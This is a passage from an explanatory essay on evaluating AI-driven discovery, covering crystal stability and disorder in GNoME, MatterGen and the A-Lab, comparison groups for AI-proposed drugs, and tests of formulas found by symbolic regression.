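A compound is stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −400 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt), and a model proposes A₃B. The four atoms of A₃B could instead form one unit of AB (two atoms at −400) and two atoms of pure A (at zero), which average −200. If A₃B has an energy of −180, it is 20 meV above this mixture and should tend to split up, even though it is far more stable than the pure elements. If its energy is −230, it is stable by 30 meV.

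On a graph of energy against composition, the convex hull is the set of straight lines joining the stable compounds. A proposed compound's energy above the hull is its height above those lines. The hull can shift as chemists add competing compounds. In this example, A₅B at −140 meV would be 7 meV below the original hull, but 13 meV above the new one once A₃B at −230 meV is included.

These calculations usually describe a crystal at absolute zero with every element in its own set of positions. In real crystals two elements often share a set of positions at random, which is called compositional disorder, and heat favours it. Mixing two elements half and half lowers the free energy by

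kT ln 2

for each atom in the shared positions, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this comes to 76 meV. If a quarter of the crystal's atoms are in shared positions, the gain is 19 meV per atom overall, enough to favour disorder over an ordered arrangement that was 10 meV more stable at absolute zero.

### What GNoME and MatterGen claimed

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a set of neural networks that predict the energies of crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million structures below the hull as it then stood. About 380,000 of them were still on the hull after GNoME's candidates were also compared with each other, and Berkeley Lab announced that it was adding these to the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials. Google's press release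 was titled "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning", and 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* quotes its comparison to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. But the 2.2 million figure supports only the first of the five claims, and GNoME had found a more stable alternative to most of those structures.

Merchant and colleagues reported that other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted to be stable. This is a form of rediscovery, and it shows that GNoME can propose compounds that exist. It doesn't show what share of the other predicted compounds could be made, because nobody had tried to make most of them.

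Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures with requested properties, such as a given stiffness. Tian Xie, who led the project, told Nature that this was much more efficient than creating millions of candidates by brute force. The preprint, *MatterGen* (2023), reported that the model's structures were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those from earlier generators, again judged by calculation. The experimental support came from a single compound, TaCr₂O₆. According to Microsoft, researchers had asked for a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals and measured 169 in the material they made.

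### Seventeen days at the A-Lab

The largest experimental test came out at the same time as GNoME. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to mix powders, bake them, grind the product and examine it with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) targeted compounds on the Materials Project's hull or within 10 meV of it, which the team had also checked against DeepMind's database. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes. If none yielded a powder that was more than half target compound, another algorithm used the reactions seen so far to suggest better recipes.

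The team originally reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, or 71%. The paper also shows why one failed attempt is weak evidence that a compound can't be made. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked, and the team later made two of the failed targets by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them more.

Other failures were due to the calculations. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that the standard physics calculation puts 120 meV above the hull. If the calculated energy of LaMnO₃ were low enough to match its stability in the laboratory, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer be predicted to be stable.

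### Identifying a powder with X-rays

The A-Lab relied on powder X-ray diffraction to decide what it had made. The instrument directs X-rays of a single wavelength λ at the powder and records how strongly they are scattered at each angle. Layers of atoms that repeat at a distance d produce a peak at an angle θ given by Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

The positions of the peaks show the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. In Rietveld refinement, analysts start from a proposed structure, calculate the pattern it would produce, and adjust the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match means the proposed structure could explain the data, but other structures may explain them equally well.

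When different metals occupy separate positions in a crystal, its X-ray diffraction pattern can have extra peaks. One of the A-Lab's targets, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to have magnesium and nickel ordered this way. Layers containing both metals would alternate with layers containing only magnesium, so the structure would repeat every 4.2 ångströms. For X-rays from a copper source, with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, sin θ is 1.54/(2 × 4.2), so θ is about 10.6°. Diffraction charts plot 2θ, so the ordered structure should produce a peak near 21°. If the two metals are mixed at random, every layer is the same on average, the structure repeats every 2.1 ångströms, and the peak disappears.

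How strong such a peak is depends on how differently the two elements scatter X-rays, which depends mainly on their numbers of electrons, Z₁ and Z₂. In the simplest alternating crystal, its strength relative to a main peak is roughly

((Z₁ − Z₂) / (Z₁ + Z₂))²

| Elements | Electrons | Relative strength of the extra peak |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium and nickel | 12 and 28 | 16% |
| Molybdenum and iridium | 42 and 77 | 9% |
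| Iron and cobalt | 26 and 27 | 0.04% |
| Tin and antimony | 50 and 51 | 0.01% |

Other atoms in the crystal change these figures but not the general pattern. Powder diffraction can easily show whether magnesium and nickel are ordered, but in practice it can't show this for tin and antimony.

### The critique

Soon after the paper appeared, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised it on X, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then contacted him about a fuller analysis. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined 43 products, which were the 41 from the original count and the two made with human help. In seven of these, the target material made up less than half of the weight. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem in the analysis of 35 of the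 other 36.

| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the elements were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The proposed structure clearly didn't fit the measured pattern | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit wasn't the predicted one | 8 |
| The compound was already in the ICSD, the main database of experimental crystal structures | 3 |

The claim that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds comes from the first row. For Mg₃NiO₄, the peak near 21° was missing. Leeman and colleagues also looked at the size of the repeating unit, which is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, about three quarters of the way from nickel oxide to magnesium oxide, as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel. The robots had combined the ingredients in the right proportions,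 but the product belonged to a family of mixtures that chemists had studied for years.

Other cases were less clear, such as Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃. Its predicted ordered form and known disordered form have almost identical diffraction patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's data with the known compound plus some tin oxide, and argued that nobody should claim a new material when known ones are enough to explain the results. The tin and antimony may still have been ordered, but the A-Lab team had no evidence that they were, and ordering was the only thing that would have made the material new.

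Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the products was new. Their fits are limited because they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they say the fits aren't definitive. But their argument about novelty mostly doesn't depend on how good the fits are. The A-Lab had treated a compound as new if the Materials Project marked it as "theoretical", meaning it had no match in the ICSD. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the ICSD lacks many known compounds, so this test was bound to count some known materials as new.

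Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He also accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair answer to complaints about poor fits, but it doesn't address whether the compounds were already known.

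### The correction

The journal published a correction in 2026. In Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction*, the team says that "new" was meant as new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers had assessed the new analysis. It confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive, because known compounds have similar patterns. The team also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake, a plain case of leakage. The result went from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57, or 63%. (These 36 aren't the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, which included the removed compound and the two made with human help.)

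The critics won the argument about novelty. The A-Lab team showed only that robots using software-written recipes can usually make a powder containing the intended compound, if a partly disordered version counts. The experiment tested recipe writing on compounds missing from the training data, and a 63% success rate is good, although recipes for close relatives may have helped. It was a much weaker test of the stability predictions. If chemists already knew a disordered compound with the same composition, making it again is little evidence that the predicted ordered one can exist.

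The two sides still disagree about some of the identifications. Leeman and colleagues called half of the fits very poor, while the corrected paper says that each of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included. Purer samples would help, because many of the A-Lab's powders contained prominent by-products. Other measurements would also help, such as chemical analysis, though chemical analysis can't reveal ordering. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, so careful identification could easily become the slowest step.

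### How many of GNoME's compounds would be disordered

The same problem affects the databases that the A-Lab's targets came from. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, picked ten compounds at random from GNoME's list of 384,870 stable structures and found a matching known structure for every one. In nine cases the known structure was more symmetrical, usually because GNoME had put elements in separate positions when they were so similar that chemists would expect them to mix, such as hafnium and zirconium. They also counted more than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the list, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful.

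Ten out of ten is striking even in such a small sample, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 100%. But a compound can match a known structure and still be new. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves say that a new composition with a known structure is a proper goal of discovery, and one of the ten impressed them for that reason. Their evidence is therefore stronger against the novelty of the predicted structures than against the novelty of the compositions.

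*Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of disorder across the whole GNoME database. The researchers trained a neural network on structures from the ICSD to predict, from a chemical formula alone, whether two or more elements will share positions. On formulas it hadn't seen, the network was right 90% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing "ordered". They then ran it on GNoME's compositions, and it classed 84% as disordered at a probability threshold of 50%, and 80% at a threshold of 70%. For the Materials Project, excluding compounds also in the ICSD, the figures were 47% and 39%.

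At the stricter threshold, the network wrongly flagged just under 5% of ordered materials in the ICSD. If that rate also held for GNoME, at least 79% of the compositions would have to be disordered for the network to flag 80% of them. Jakob and colleagues point out that it may not hold, because GNoME's compounds are unlike those the network learned from, and they call the estimate quite uncertain. They also checked the network on unusual materials. At the lower threshold, it flagged nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten compounds and 16 of 23 A-Lab products with known disordered versions. However, these checks could only reveal disorder that the network missed, not how often it wrongly flags ordered materials.

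A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a different model to pick out the GNoME structures that chemists could probably make. Of those with four elements, 81% contained at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have made. Most of GNoME's many-metal compounds included two metals of similar size, which are more likely to mix.

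Jakob and colleagues still call the databases invaluable, and note that an ordered structure can give a rough idea of a disordered material's properties. But novelty checks have to include disordered compounds. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) argues that checks that leave them out routinely label particular orderings of known materials as new, and so overstate the rate of discovery.

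### MatterGen's one compound

Microsoft's researchers acknowledged this risk in their preprint, writing that MatterGen might generate several ordered versions of the same disordered material. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) notes that the researchers used software to match ordered structures with disordered ones, but the matching didn't prevent a dispute over TaCr₂O₆.

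Microsoft reported a sample that was already a disordered version of the prediction, with tantalum and chromium sharing positions in a ratio of 1 to 2. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) points out that chemists had reported the same structure with a ratio of 1 to 1 in 1971, and that this compound was in the reference data Microsoft used to check for novelty. Microsoft's refinement also assumed that the atoms don't vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. When Juelsholt refitted the data, the fit improved and the ratio was 43 to 57, closer to that of the known compound. Juelsholt cautions that this composition may be wrong too, because Microsoft didn't describe the instrument in enough detail.

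Nobody had reported the exact 1-to-2 ratio before, so the prediction was new only if a new ratio in a known family of mixtures counts as new. Juelsholt thinks it generally doesn't, since anyone could predict endless new materials that way. That seems right, unless the new ratio has some advantage. The known 1-to-1 compound has a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, higher than the 169 that Microsoft measured for its material, so the new ratio had no advantage in the property Microsoft was looking for. But Juelsholt's subtitle, which says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", is too strong, because the tantalum-chromium oxides that Juelsholt lists from the training data have other ratios. Juelsholt didn't contact Microsoft's team before publishing, but commends them for acknowledging the problem of disorder and sharing the data that made the refit possible.

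### Thirty-four predictions from public databases

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent experiment designed with these problems in mind. They chose 34 three-element compounds that were on or near the hull in at least one of three public databases. They used an electric arc to melt the ingredients together, heated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and fitted both ordered and disordered structures to the X-ray patterns.

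| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted stable structure formed | 6 |
| A different, slightly less stable ordered structure formed | 2 |
| A disordered version of the prediction formed | 10 |
| Another random mixture formed | 1 |
| The sample split into other compounds | 11 |
| The researchers couldn't identify the result | 4 |

Three of the eight ordered compounds were already known. One was in the ICSD, although the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical". The researchers found the relevant papers only in a more thorough search after the experiments. They count three compounds as entirely new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. They also determined the first structure for YCoSi₃, which a 1974 paper had listed without a structure.

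In three of the ten disordered cases, the predicted structure could have formed. Two of these contained iron and cobalt, and the peaks that would reveal ordering are at most 0.04% as strong as the strongest peak. The definition of success was also somewhat generous, because the databases can predict different structures for the same composition and matching any stable one counted. GdPt₂Ge, for example, formed the structure that one database predicted, but not the one predicted by the database it was chosen from.

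Whether a compound counted as stable also often depended on the database. Of 31 compounds listed in more than one, 14 were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

These results don't give a general success rate. The researchers could only test compounds they could make by arc melting from elements they had, and melting may favour disorder. Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with very different results. In one, on a single well-understood chemical family, 15 of 16 attempted compounds formed as predicted. In the other, on sulfides and selenides, none of 15 did.

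The experiment also tested the disorder network independently. The network had put the chance of disorder above 50% for 14 of the 34 compounds. None of these formed an ordered structure that the researchers could confirm, and nine formed a disordered version. Eleven compounds had a disorder probability below 20%, were below the hull in one of the databases, and had structures that would not distort spontaneously, according to a further calculation. All eight successes were among these eleven.

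That is a very good record for a filter that needs no new quantum-mechanical calculations, but the researchers identified this combination after they knew the results. At least one of the eight was also in the ICSD, so the disorder network may have trained on it. A proper test would be to apply the same three criteria to compounds that nobody has tried to make, and then try to make them.

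## Comparison groups: testing machine-proposed drugs

A success rate such as the A-Lab's 63% is hard to interpret without knowing how often chemists' own recipes would have worked on the same compounds. Drug researchers have the same problem. A successful laboratory test is evidence that a drug proposed by a model works, but it doesn't show that the model improved the odds of finding one, because candidates chosen without the model sometimes work too.

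The hit rate is the share of tested candidates that work, so it is a measured version of the positive predictive value. A comparison group is a set of candidates chosen in another way and tested in the same experiment. If 12 of a model's 100 compounds work and only 1 of 100 random compounds does, the model has probably helped a lot. If 10 of the random compounds work, the model may have added nothing.

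An experimental control, such as cells that receive no drug, shows what the drug does, but a comparison group is needed to show whether another way of choosing drugs would have found an equally good one.

### Fair comparisons

| Comparison group | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| Random picks from the same library | The method can tell promising compounds from others |
| An older method's picks | The method improves on what laboratories already have |
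| An expert's picks | The method could improve on human judgement |

The comparison is fair only if both groups go through the same tests and meet the same definition of a hit. A laboratory can raise its hit rate just by accepting weaker compounds, and definitions vary widely. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes one project that counted a compound as a hit if it halved the target's activity at a concentration below 300 micromolar (μM) in its first campaign, 200 μM in its second and 150 μM in its third. A stricter standard would be 1 μM.

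*MoLRSI* (2026) reports hit rates for 107 compounds selected by an AI agent and 241 selected by experts. Both groups used the same numerical threshold for a hit, but the tests came from different studies and may have followed different protocols. Any difference in hit rates could therefore come from how the laboratories tested the compounds rather than from who selected them.

Comparisons within one campaign avoid much of this problem. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) re-examines a search of 1.7 billion molecules in which the original researchers tested 1,521 compounds. Of the 174 compounds they picked manually, 45 (26%) were hits, compared with 149 of the 776 (19%) picked automatically. A gap this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The manual hits also tended to bind more strongly. If people chose mainly from the compounds that the computer had ranked highest,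 part of their advantage came from the ranking. Of the 50 tested compounds with the best ranks, 26 (52%) were hits. But hit rates rose steadily with rank under only one of two definitions of a hit, and the published data don't show which definition is right.

### Five drug targets for liver fibrosis

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents, built on the Gemini 2.0 language model, that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. It is well known for matching an unpublished result on bacteria, but its test on liver fibrosis (a build-up of scar tissue) is more useful here because it had a comparison group.

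In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, contribute to liver fibrosis. It suggested blocking the proteins HDAC, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, one of the researchers, Gary Peltz of Stanford University, reviewed the literature and chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

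The researchers tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, tiny clumps of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. They added a protein called TGFβ to trigger scarring and measured the glow of a fluorescent marker in the cells that make collagen, the main material of scars. They also counted cells to check whether the drugs were poisoning them. For comparison, some organoids received neither TGFβ nor a drug, some received only TGFβ, and some received TGFβ with a drug already known to reduce scarring. The known drugs worked, which showed that the test could detect a useful drug.

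| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Drugs that reduced scarring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1 | 1 |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | 3 |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | 0 |
| EZH2 | Expert | 1 | 0 |
| SMARCA2/4 | Expert | 1 | 0 |

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) presents this as two successes out of three for Co-Scientist and none out of two for Peltz. If success had nothing to do with who chose the target, the probability of a split at least this favourable to Co-Scientist would be 30% by Fisher's exact test. Two successes can fall among five targets in ten ways, and in three of those both are among Co-Scientist's three.

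Even a perfect result would not have met the usual 5% standard in a test this small.

| Co-Scientist | Expert | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 30% |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 10% |
| 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 7% |
| 6 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 2% |

Counting drugs instead of targets gives four successes out of five against none out of two, and a probability of 14%. But the three BRD4 drugs act on the same protein, so they aren't three independent successes.

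The comparison also depends on the choices of one expert, Peltz, who helped run the study. According to Google DeepMind (2026), he based them on how prominent they were in the fibrosis literature. Someone trying to beat Co-Scientist might have chosen differently. However, PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* quotes the researchers as saying that they gave Co-Scientist a single prompt. With repeated prompts, they could have tested only the most promising answer.

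Earlier experiments had already found that the successful HDAC drug, a cancer drug called vorinostat, reduced liver scarring in rodents and made the relevant cells less active in a dish. EZH2 drugs had also reduced scarring in two mouse models, yet the one tested here failed. It may not work in people, or the organoids may not have shown its effect because they contain no immune cells. The researchers added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether it could prevent scarring, whereas patients usually need treatment for existing scars.

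### Leukaemia and eye disease

The 2026 *Nature* paper on Co-Scientist includes the fibrosis work and a search for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that Co-Scientist, without further human input, proposed KIRA6, a compound nobody had tested against this cancer. Biologists already knew KIRA6 blocks an enzyme involved in the cell's response to stress. It killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells.

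The healthy cells are a good control, because a compound that kills them as readily as cancer cells would not be a useful cancer drug, but they are not a comparison group for Co-Scientist. To judge its choice, researchers would need to know how often compounds picked by a leukaemia specialist, or at random from similar enzyme blockers, do as well in the same cells.

A second *Nature* paper describes Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Its developers asked it to find treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. As Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, describe it, the work went as follows:

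1. Robin's literature-search agents proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and assessed drugs that might do this.
2. People tested ten of the drugs in the laboratory.
3. Robin's data-analysis agent found that one of them, Y-27632, increased the clearing of debris. This drug blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase.
4. Robin proposed a second set of drugs, and people tested those too.

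The best drug in the second set was ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker. According to Clinical Laboratory International, cells treated with it cleared 1.89 times as much debris as cells that received only the solvent.

Doctors in Japan already used ripasudil for glaucoma, another eye disease. Genentech's *Retina Pipeline 2023* (2022) also lists a different Rho kinase blocker among the drugs that companies were developing for the retina. So the idea of using such drugs in the retina already existed, though ripasudil may have been a new proposal for this disease. Once Y-27632 had worked, a chemist would probably have tried related drugs next. A fairer test of Robin would compare its first ten choices with ten from an eye specialist, without telling the laboratory staff who chose which.

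In a commentary on both papers, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine points out that their successful hypotheses largely recombine published facts. That needn't matter to a patient, but it makes it more important to compare the systems with experts or simple literature searches, which could turn up the same facts. Robin's developers estimate that it did in less than two hours the thinking that would take people 872 to 937 hours, but they didn't time scientists doing the same work.

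Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the drugs from both systems still need preclinical and clinical testing. In Robin's case, the experiment measured how well cells clear debris, and Robin had only hypothesised that improving this would help patients.

### The CACHE challenges

CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, tests competing methods on the same protein in the same laboratories. The predictions are blind, as in CASP, but CACHE has to buy and test each proposed compound.

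*CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes how a CACHE challenge works. Applicants score one another's proposed methods without knowing whose they are, and the organisers invite the top 25. Each team picks up to 100 compounds from a commercial catalogue, and laboratories test whether they bind to the target protein. Teams with a hit can then pick up to 50 similar compounds. If several of these bind too, the original hit is less likely to be a fluke or a faulty sample. An independent committee of industry scientists assesses the results.

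| Challenge | Target protein | Compounds tested in round 1 | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | LRRK2, linked to Parkinson's disease | 1,955 | 73 | 3.7% |
| #2 | Nsp13, from the COVID-19 virus | 1,957 | About 14 | 0.7% |
| #3 | Nsp3, from the same virus | 1,739 | 28 | 1.6% |

We can't tell from these rates whether the field is improving, because the proteins and the standards of proof differed between challenges. In the third challenge, the laboratories also soaked every compound into crystals of the protein. They found 22 compounds in the binding site that hadn't passed the earlier tests, probably because they bind very weakly. Counting them would raise the hit rate from 1.6% to 2.9%.

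Most hits were far from being drugs. Li, Ackloo and colleagues (2024) report in *CACHE Challenge #1* that the second round confirmed seven families of compounds, which bound LRRK2 at 18 to 140 μM. Drug developers often want compounds that bind at concentrations about a thousand times lower. However, this part of LRRK2 was a difficult target, because nobody had found a compound that binds to it before.

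Neither challenge included random compounds, so the hit rates don't show how much the teams improved on chance. The teams can still be compared with one another. Conscience, the organisation that runs CACHE, lists performance relative to everyone's pooled choices among the usual measures in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the third challenge, nine of the 23 teams produced all 28 hits. If the teams had been equally good, about seven would have had no hits by chance, but 14 had none. Some teams were probably better, though a team can also get several hits at once from one promising chemical family.

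Machine learning had no clear advantage. In the first challenge, methods that used it to speed up the search did about as well as exhaustive physics-based docking, which fits each compound into the protein by computer. In the third challenge, four of the six teams that didn't use machine learning were among the seven winners, compared with three of the 17 that did. Chance alone would favour the teams without machine learning this strongly less than 5% of the time. But researchers could compare these workflows in dozens of ways, so the look-elsewhere effect applies here too. Also, five of the seven successful workflows in the first challenge used deep learning.

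The third challenge asked for compounds unlike those already known to bind Nsp3. More than 85% of the entries were chemically new, but 27 of the 28 hits imitated the same part of the protein's natural partner as earlier compounds. Herasymenko and colleagues suggest that either the catalogue contains no good alternatives or current methods can't find them. A useful comparison group would be compounds that a chemist picked simply because they resembled known binders. If these did equally well, the elaborate searches would have added little.

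Later CACHE challenges also tested whether teams could go beyond known chemistry. In the fourth challenge, CACHE gave entrants a target with more than 800 known binders, all chemically related, and asked for something new. The target in the fifth challenge had over 3,000 known binders but no experimental structure. Conscience (2026) set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for first-round predictions in the eighth challenge.

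### Rentosertib: from computer to clinic

Rentosertib shows how the evidence changes as a drug moves from the laboratory to patients. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose which protein to block, TNIK, and to design the molecule.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the drug reduced scarring in animals. The researchers then gave the drug or a placebo to 78 healthy volunteers in a Phase 1 trial to test its safety and how the body handles it. Because the volunteers were healthy, the trial couldn't show whether the drug treats fibrosis.

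In the Phase 2 trial, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting what. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* gives these results for the placebo and the schedule with the best result, 60 milligrams once a day:

| | Placebo | Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day |
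|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 |
| Patients with at least one adverse event | 71% | 83% |
| Average change in lung capacity | −20.3 ml | +98.4 ml |
| 95% confidence interval | −116.1 to 75.6 ml | 10.9 to 185.9 ml |

Lung capacity here means forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It usually falls as the disease progresses, so a rise is encouraging. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and the evidence of benefit is weak. The difference between the two groups is about 119 ml, and a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about −10 to 250 ml, which is consistent with no benefit. Picking the best of three schedules also makes a chance difference more likely. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

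Insilico began a Phase 3 trial in September 2026. Phase 3 trials are usually larger and longer, which helps with both weaknesses. Four times as many patients per group would roughly halve the width of the interval, and longer treatment can show whether a benefit lasts.

The placebo group lets researchers test the drug, but not the AI that proposed it. If Phase 3 succeeds, patients may have a useful new treatment, and Insilico will have shown that its approach can produce one. To find out whether AI chooses drugs better than other methods do, researchers would have to follow many AI-proposed drugs, including abandoned ones, and compare their success rate with that of other drugs for similar diseases, starting from the same stage.

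## Mechanistic follow-up: formulas found by symbolic regression

A successful trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why. An explanation gives scientists more to test, and each test is another chance to find out that they were wrong. In mechanistic follow-up, scientists try to explain why a learned regularity holds, then test what else should be true if the explanation is right. This is easiest when the model is a formula short enough to read, and symbolic regression is a way to find such formulas.

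### How the search works

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed formula, such as y = ax + b, and finds the values of a and b that fit the data best. Symbolic regression also searches for the form of the formula. Liao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmology with one galaxy*, describe a typical search:

1. Build random formulas out of variables, numbers, operations such as + and ×, and functions such as logarithms.
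2. Score each formula on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for length.
3. Keep the best formulas, swap pieces between them, and make small random changes, such as turning a + into a ×.
4. Repeat for many generations.

The search penalizes longer formulas because it would otherwise keep adding terms to fit the noise. Liao and colleagues searched for a formula that gives the density of matter in the universe, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 in their simulations. They added 0.0001 to each formula's mean squared error for every operation or constant. Suppose a formula with 10 of these is typically wrong by 0.050, and one with 16 is typically wrong by 0.045. Their totals are 0.0025 + 0.0010 = 0.0035 and 0.0020 + 0.0016 = 0.0036, so the shorter formula wins. If the penalty were half as large, the longer one would win, and the data don't determine which penalty is right.

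### Two formulas for one pendulum

Suppose a student measures how far the weight on a one-metre pendulum rises above its lowest point, to the nearest millimetre, at angles up to 45°. Two formulas for the height in metres are

h = 1 − cos θ  and  h = θ²/2 − θ⁴/24

with the angle θ in radians.

| Angle | 1 − cos θ | θ²/2 − θ⁴/24 |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 30° | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| 45° | 0.293 | 0.293 |
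| 90° | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 180° | 2.000 | 0.876 |
| 270° | 1.000 | −9.444 |

The student's measurements can't distinguish between the two formulas, and neither can a held-out test on other angles below 45°. But if the pendulum swings over the top to 270°, the second formula predicts a position for the weight more than nine metres below the lowest point it can reach.

Scientists have four ways to test whether a formula is a law or only a fit:

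- It should hold outside the range of the data used to find it. Here, one measurement at 180° would settle the matter.
- Its units and limiting cases should be right. After a full turn the weight is back where it started, so the height should be zero. The first formula gives zero and the second gives −45 metres. Both formulas also give a pure number where there should be a length, which is a clue that the pendulum's length is missing.
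- It should follow from accepted theory. Geometry gives the height as L(1 − cos θ) for a pendulum of length L. The second formula follows too, but only as an approximation for small angles.
- It should predict the outcome of an intervention, which means changing something on purpose. Doubling the length should double every height, which L(1 − cos θ) predicts. Neither of the student's formulas does, because the length is hidden in their constants.

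### Laws of motion from video

Schmidt and Lipson (2009) made the best-known claim for symbolic regression in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. They used motion tracking to record a pendulum, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) and gliders on an air track. Then they searched for quantities that stay constant as the system moves, as energy does without friction.

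Many formulas stay constant for trivial reasons. For example, sin²x + cos²x is always 1, whatever x does. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a formula to predict how the variables change together. If f(x, y) stays constant, small changes in x and y must satisfy

Δx/Δy = −(∂f/∂y) / (∂f/∂x)

where ∂f/∂x is how fast f changes when only x changes. The left side comes from the data and the right side from the formula. For the trivial formula, the right side is 0/0, which predicts nothing.

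For each system, the program returned about ten formulas, each the most accurate of its length, and the researchers picked one by hand. Accuracy tended to jump at a certain length and barely improve after that. In all their experiments, the formula at the jump was an exact law of physics. For the double pendulum, it was the formula for total energy.

The formula the program found depended heavily on the range of the data. When the researchers supplied only fast, chaotic swings of the double pendulum, it found conservation of angular momentum, which is simpler than the energy law but only approximately true when gravity is negligible. With only slow swings, it found small-angle approximations. It found the exact energy law when it had both kinds of data. When the researchers removed sine and cosine from the building blocks, the program described the single pendulum with θ² and θ⁴ terms, much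 like the student's second formula.

They also ran a version of the intervention test on simulated double pendulums with different masses and lengths. They refitted the constants for each pendulum and searched for formulas linking the constants to the masses and lengths. One constant came out as 19.6 divided by the upper arm's length, and 19.6 is twice the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared.

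### Did the search already contain the physics?

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, argue that this is false. Their first point is that the published criterion for systems with more than two variables can't work at all. It replaces the two derivatives with

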